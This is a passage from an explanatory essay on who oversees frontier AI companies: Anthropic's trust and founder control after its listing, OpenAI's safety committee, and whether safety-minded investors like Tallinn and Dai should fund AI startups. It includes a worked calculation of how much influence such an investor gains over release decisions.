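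The trust also can't directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit points out, and would have to work through the directors it elects. Commentators disagree about who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that the filing shows who can pause a release, and that investors should ask whether this authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board.

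### What Anthropic's overseers can see

Anthropic's directors have the same broad right to company records as other Delaware directors. The two on the safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, could ask for test logs or question the people who ran the tests, though like any directors, they have to know what to ask for.

The trustees get information less directly than directors do. A 2024 version of Anthropic's scaling policy required managers who decided to go ahead after a risk assessment to share the assessment with the board and the trust first. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The directors elected by the trust can probably also tell the trust what they learn, because Delaware courts have generally allowed directors to share information with shareholders who have a right to appoint a director.

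Ordinary shareholders have no such connection. Early investors had one until the listing, because the holders of voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Class F and Class A shareholders now fill all the seats the trust doesn't, so the founders' votes decide who replaces her. Google and Amazon hold non-voting Class N shares, so they can't vote on any of these seats.

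A shareholder can still try to get the safety and risk committee's papers under Delaware's inspection law. The trust's own papers are harder to get, because the trust is a separate body. Before the listing, loops complained that even the agreement setting out the trust's powers was not public.

### Could the founders override the trust?

Critics have long worried that the trustees could be overruled. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier online essay, raised the possibility that investors could do it. Anthropic had disclosed that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it had not disclosed how large a majority was needed. If the threshold was low, Google, Amazon and a few funds might have reached it together.

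That danger now looks smaller. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven founders as well as a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, so a single founder can stop outside investors from doing it.

The founders are now the greater concern. In the same NPR report, republished by Head Topics, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School gave the example of a dispute over whether to delay a model for a couple of months of extra tests. He said the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights". thezvi also concludes from the prospectus that founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Both describe the founders acting with employees, so the founders' 50.1 percent is probably not enough for this vote.

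Head Topics puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* counts employees among the main threats to an AI company's mission because of financial stakes like these.

Anthropic's rules may weaken that motive somewhat. Employees vote on such matters through Class E shares, which have no economic rights. On thezvi's reading of the filing, employees receive these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If so, those who pledged the most would have the most votes. They might still want a high share price, because it would let their chosen charities do more.

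The founders have pledged 80 percent of their Anthropic shares to charity. The Straits Times reports that their special share will begin to expire when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. After that, the trust should have more influence, but this could be decades away.

Anthropic argues in the filing that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and warns that their decisions may hurt shareholders financially. It points out that it restricted access to Mythos Preview and chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. Both decisions gave up revenue, but Anthropic made them before the founders' special share existed, so they are better evidence about the founders than about the new voting structure.

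The structure protects the founders equally well from investors who want faster releases and from safety-minded investors who want more tests.

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI gives its outside overseers clearer power over releases. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation owns 26 percent of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors.

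The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and stop a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI agreed to this in a memorandum with California's attorney general, who had been reviewing its restructuring and is harder to replace than an investor with a side letter.

An internal group of OpenAI staff assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee doesn't approve every release, but it can intervene. To do so in time, it has to hear about a problem before customers get the model.

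The 2025 agreements deal with part of this problem. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He can still attend all the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive, which is better access than most investors' observers have. But he might still not learn of a skipped test if nobody had told the directors about it.

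Paul Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's trust, joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026 and is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. Many other foundation directors sit on both boards, which worries Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law. She told Stokel-Walker that for them "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She added that outsiders can't easily judge how well OpenAI is governed, because the law requires it to publish so little.

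OpenAI's backers probably learn less from this committee than Anthropic's shareholders could from theirs. The committee belongs to the foundation, which has no shareholders, so someone who owns part of the business can't simply demand its minutes as records of the business's own committee. In a November 2025 interview, Kolter wouldn't say whether the committee had ever used its main power, which is to stop or delay a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

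### Do outsiders make good overseers?

The legal scholar Gad Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), doubts that such bodies protect the public much. One reason is that formal control is not the only kind. A startup depends on investors for money, large technology companies for computing power, and founders for knowledge, and any of them can threaten to withhold what they provide. Even an overseer who cares only about the public may give in to keep the company from failing.

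OpenAI's crisis in 2023 fits this argument. The board had the legal power to fire Altman but couldn't keep the staff without him. The newer committee may have an easier time, because delaying one model threatens employees much less than removing their chief executive does.

Weiss's other main objection is about competence. Overseers with no financial stake may help if a company behaves dangerously because its managers put profit first. But if the managers honestly fail to notice a danger, such overseers could do worse than the founders, who know far more about the product.

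This objection doesn't apply equally to the two companies. Kolter and Christiano are AI researchers who could find the weaknesses in a test themselves. Neither member of Anthropic's safety and risk committee has that background, although one heads a drug company and should know a good deal about running trials before a product's release. thezvi thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a good governance body, but not an AI safety body. A trustee can hire experts, though, just as an investor can.

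Weiss also thinks these structures have drawbacks. Founders who might lose control to outsiders may put less into the company, and investors may prefer a rival with ordinary terms. OpenAI and Anthropic could attract money and staff anyway because they were famous, but Larkfield might not be able to. He is also skeptical of capping investors' profits, as OpenAI did before its restructuring. An investor whose profits are capped has less reason to accept a costly delay now in return for a more valuable company later.

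Weiss's argument rests mainly on theory. In a shorter version published by ECGI, a corporate governance research institute, he says that two companies are too few to support general conclusions, and suggests that such structures may do more to advertise a company's commitment to safety than to enforce it.

A company can use its oversight structure as advertising, which is a particular risk for backers because a famous trustee or a committee with an impressive name can make further questions seem unnecessary. Larkfield could set up a committee with two outside experts and still tell its investors nothing. To be useful to investors, the committee would need direct access to the test records and a duty to tell them, before each release, whether the company had run every test it promised.

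## Should someone worried about AI fund a startup whose safety work they cannot see?

An investor who can't get any of these terms, and may never learn whether a company ran the tests it promised, could still have reasons to buy its shares. Jaan Tallinn gave most of these reasons online in 2025, in reply to criticism of his investment in Anthropic. He described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety".

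Tallinn said he was open to a better policy, but that it would have to account for three things: prominent AI founders can easily raise money without him, he gives more to charity when he is richer, and his giving matters more if AI advances quickly. He had told Semafor in 2023 that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". Investors like him also hope that a stake will give them a say in what the company does.

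Safety-minded investors need to see inside a startup only if they hope to influence it. They can take the place of a less careful investor, or get rich and give the money away, without reading a single test result.

### Would the founders have raised the money anyway?

Suppose a venture fund is ready to invest $50 million in a startup, but a safety-minded investor puts in the money instead. The startup raises the same amount, but has one fewer shareholder pressing for early releases. Tallinn believes something like this happened in Anthropic's first round. He thinks venture investors tend to dismiss the dangers of AI because startups in other fields rarely do more harm than good. At an event in San Francisco, he heard leading technology executives talk about wanting to create lots of externalities, or effects on outsiders, as though these could only be good.

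Nobody can test Tallinn's claim that Anthropic would have raised the money without him, and any investor would like to believe that their money didn't speed up something dangerous. One critic argued that plenty of investors want to fund Anthropic now, but that the early ones were harder to replace. Tallinn's best evidence is that several other companies started by former OpenAI staff got venture funding from the beginning. That makes his claim plausible, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would have raised the same amount as quickly.

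The venture fund also still has its $50 million. If it invests in a competitor instead, AI companies as a group end up with $50 million more than if the safety-minded investor had bought government bonds.

Tallinn worried from the start that Anthropic would add to the competition, or "proliferation", as he put it to Semafor. In 2026 he told Hsu that Demis Hassabis had hoped DeepMind would build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the time to make AI safer. Tallinn said that plan failed once OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others existed. He had funded Anthropic himself. He isn't responsible for the lost lead if Anthropic would have started without him, but he can't be sure that it would have.

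Replacing an investor who is careless about safety also helps only if investors have some influence. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* raises the possibility that investors have little influence over the leading labs, in which case it matters little who owns the shares. Anthropic looks close to that point now that its founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes. In a young startup, a large venture fund might get a board seat, so keeping it out could matter a good deal. But a backer who signs the standard documents and always votes with the lead investor will have much the same effect as the fund they replaced.

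### A backer's name is harder to replace

A venture fund could have replaced Tallinn's money, but not his reputation among people who worry about AI. He thought it plausible that pointing to like-minded investors helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he wasn't sure. The critic who thought early investors were hard to replace argued that most of Anthropic's early talent joined because safety-minded people seemed to endorse it, and that a very large part of the company's value therefore depends on that endorsement. His claim is hard to check because many early employees knew the founders and might have followed them anyway.

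Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round, partly because he didn't want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. He also wanted to stay out of work that he thought made a catastrophe more likely, and to avoid becoming biased in the company's favor. He based his view of Dario Amodei's approach to safety on a private document that Amodei wrote before starting Anthropic.

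Anthropic had invited several people from the AI safety and effective altruism communities to invest. Dai considered whether it wanted them to hold it to account, but the terms made him doubt it. As he remembered the terms, investors would have put their money into a special-purpose vehicle, and its manager, who wasn't known for worrying about AI, would have cast all the votes. When told that this is common for startups, Dai accepted that but noted that such a vehicle can also let its members direct their own share of the votes. He concluded that Anthropic apparently wanted the implicit approval of the people it had invited.

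Tallinn agreed that investing can look like approval, and said this had given him pause too. He had discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky around the time of the investment. But when he tried to imagine a world in which he had declined, it didn't seem obviously better, though he added that the difference might not be visible yet.

He also conceded that critics had a fair point if they judged his choice as a rule for everyone like him. Ten safety-minded investors might each put $5 million into a $50 million round, and each might be right that the startup could easily replace one of them. But if all ten declined, the startup would have to find the whole $50 million elsewhere. Tallinn linked this to functional decision theory, in which people choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. Dai doubted that the theory applies well to humans, whose motives differ too much,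 and Dai's own reasons for declining didn't depend on it.

Dai gave up a large return by declining to invest. He remembered the round as valuing Anthropic at $1 billion, while NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* gives a PitchBook figure of about $461 million. At its listing price, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. Dai has said he doesn't regret declining, because he has trouble finding people or projects to fund that he is confident won't do more harm than good.

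### Does owning shares make it harder to object?

Investors can object only to what they know about, and even the best-connected backers of the leading labs have brought about few known changes through their access.

A growing stake can also make an investor less inclined to object. Someone whose $2 million has become $130 million could lose a large sum if a model came out six months late. The critic called this a huge moral hazard and pointed out that supporting regulation could also cost such an investor a great deal. He also thought that people around the company would try to win the investor over, and that companies implicitly ask their investors not to criticize them. He thought investors who criticized a company would at least lose their place in its later funding rounds.

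Another participant disagreed, saying it was fine to invest and then state one's views publicly, including that the investment wasn't an endorsement. Tallinn has more or less done this. Two years after leading Anthropic's first round, he told Semafor that the company was "dealing with dangerous stuff" and that he wasn't sure it, or anyone, should be. He also kept campaigning for a pause. So investors can still speak out after buying a stake, at least if they are as rich and well known as Tallinn.

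But Tallinn was criticizing what everyone could see. An investor who learns in confidence that a company skipped a test usually can't talk about it publicly, and an investor who has become too forgiving may not notice the change.

### Can the profits pay for safety work?

The case for donating the profits looks very good in hindsight. Anthropic's first investors paid the equivalent of about 26 cents a share in 2021, according to the German market report *Anthropic Aktie*. A $10 million investment at that price was worth about $3.2 billion before tax at the listing price of $83. Tallinn told Hsu that the world very likely spends less than $1 billion a year on AI safety. At that rate, the $3.2 billion could have paid for all of it for more than three years.

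Few investments do nearly as well as this one, and nobody could have counted on its success. NDTV Profit relays a CNBC report that when he invested, Tallinn didn't expect the company to make a profit. If that is right, he can't have invested mainly to raise money for safety work, even though doing so fits his general policy.

The money can also arrive too late. In 2025, Tallinn agreed that illiquid shares greatly limited his giving and that his policy works poorly if very powerful AI arrives soon. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he makes many of his grants, gave $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024. He said those figures exclude about half of his giving, and he blamed illiquidity and cryptocurrency prices for limiting how much he gave.

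A stock market listing doesn't let all investors sell immediately. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*, holders of less than 0.5 percent of Anthropic can start selling on 15 December 2026. That is more than five years after the first funding round. Larger holders may have to wait up to a year from the listing. The prospectus staggers the sales over more than 15 dates, some of which depend on when the company reports its results (Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*). Investors can sometimes sell privately before a listing, as FTX's bankruptcy managers did in 2024, but they need a willing buyer and often the company's consent.

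Some investors will also give away less than they intended. In KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the historian Benjamin Soskis says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares, but they can withdraw their pledges, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. An investor who worries about changing their mind could put the shares in a charity at the start. Moskovitz put his Anthropic stake in a charity, but only in 2025.

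Tallinn says his money matters more if AI advances quickly. This is a good argument for AI shares in particular, because they should be worth most in that case. But other donors' shares will have risen too. KSL puts the co-founders' pledge at $112 billion at the listing price. If they gave 1 percent of that to AI safety, it would exceed Tallinn's upper estimate of the world's annual spending on it. A new investor's donation would then achieve less, because others would already have funded the best projects.

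Funders may not even be able to tell whether a particular grant helps. Tallinn told Hsu that much of the AI safety community's technical research has also helped companies build more capable systems.

### An illustrative calculation

If an investor puts $50 million into a startup, and other investors would otherwise have supplied 90 percent of that money, the startup has $5 million more than it would have had.

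While the investor owns the shares, the startup plans one release without a test it promised. The investor has a 20 percent chance of learning this beforehand, a 50 percent chance of objecting if they learn it, and a 10 percent chance of getting the managers to run the test if they object. Together, these give the investor a 1 percent chance of changing the decision. A hundred such investments would add $500 million to capability-focused startups and, on average, change one decision.

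| Situation | Learns in time | Objects | Changes the decision | Overall chance | Added capital per decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 20% | 50% | 10% | 1% | $500 million |
| Signed statement about tests before each release | 80% | 50% | 10% | 4% | $125 million |
| The statement, plus a right to withhold a payment | 80% | 50% | 30% | 12% | $42 million |
| Both terms, but a growing stake makes the investor reluctant | 80% | 25% | 30% | 6% | $83 million |
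| No information at all | 0% | 50% | 10% | 0% | No decision changes |

Doubling any of the three chances doubles the investor's chance of success, but the chance that managers give way is the lowest and so has the most room to rise. With the starting figures, the investor would succeed 5 percent of the time if they learned of every lapse, 2 percent if they always objected, and 10 percent if the managers always gave way. A safety-minded investor should therefore ask for a remedy as well as information, though a remedy is useless to someone who never hears about the lapse.

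The estimate that others would have supplied 90 percent of the money anyway matters just as much, and no contract can improve it. With the other starting figures unchanged, if others would have supplied 99 percent, the investment adds only $500,000, or $50 million per decision changed. If they would have supplied half, it adds $25 million, or $2.5 billion per decision changed.

Founders who could raise 90 percent of the money elsewhere may refuse to give an investor the right to withhold payment. They might accept it if others would have supplied only 40 percent, but then the investor is adding $30 million to the startup's funding. At a 12 percent chance of success, that is $250 million per decision changed, which is better than the starting case but far worse than the $42 million in the 90 percent case. An investor who says both that the money makes no difference and that it buys real influence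 needs to explain why the founders would listen.

The calculation leaves out donated profits and the value of the investor's name. It also counts all lapses as equally serious. Preventing a lapse that would have led to a catastrophe could justify far more than $500 million of added capital, but getting a company to repeat a minor test would not.

### What else could the investor do?

An investor who declines adds no capital and stays free to criticize the company, but a private refusal doesn't warn anyone else. Dai thinks he first mentioned his refusal in public in 2023, about two years after the round. He had felt it would be bad etiquette to discuss a document he had read in private. An engineer considering a job at Anthropic in 2021 could have known that Tallinn had invested, but not that Dai had refused.

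An investor could instead donate the money to outside evaluators. By Tallinn's rough figures, $50 million is at least 5 percent of a year's spending on AI safety but only 0.005 percent of the roughly $1 trillion that goes into AI infrastructure and training. He warned that estimates of safety spending depend on what counts as safety. Evaluators still need the company's permission to test an unreleased model, and the donor won't get the money back. But a grant doesn't give the company more capital, and if the evaluators publish their findings, everyone can read them.

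A more cautious investor could wait until the company goes public. In Anthropic's offering, the company sold about 98 percent of the shares, so it received most of the buyers' money. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that investors wanted several times as many shares as were available, so the company could easily have replaced any one of them. Someone who buys on Nasdaq afterwards pays another shareholder rather than the company. A higher share price still helps the company raise money and pay its staff, but one ordinary purchase hardly affects the price.

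Public shares are easy to sell, and buying them doesn't imply much approval, since anyone can do it. But they give an ordinary buyer almost no say in the company and much less chance of making profits to donate. For Anthropic to repeat its 300-fold rise, it would have to be worth about $450 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year. On 24 November, five days after the listing, the shares fell as low as $80.01, below the offering price. Owning public shares can also bias people by giving them a reason to hope for an AI boom.

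Someone who still wants to invest early could publish their concerns first. A critic suggested this to Tallinn in the 2025 exchange, arguing that it would help engineers decide whether to apply for jobs and make executives easier to hold to account. It would also weaken the impression that the investor had checked and approved the company's safety work. Before buying shares in Larkfield, for example, the investor could have written that the company promised a five-day biology trial before each release but gave shareholders no right to be told whether it took place.

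The investor would need to publish this before receiving any confidential papers, because the investors' agreement would limit what they could say afterwards. Founders with other offers might turn the investor away, but the investor would then learn how the founders respond to criticism before owning any shares.
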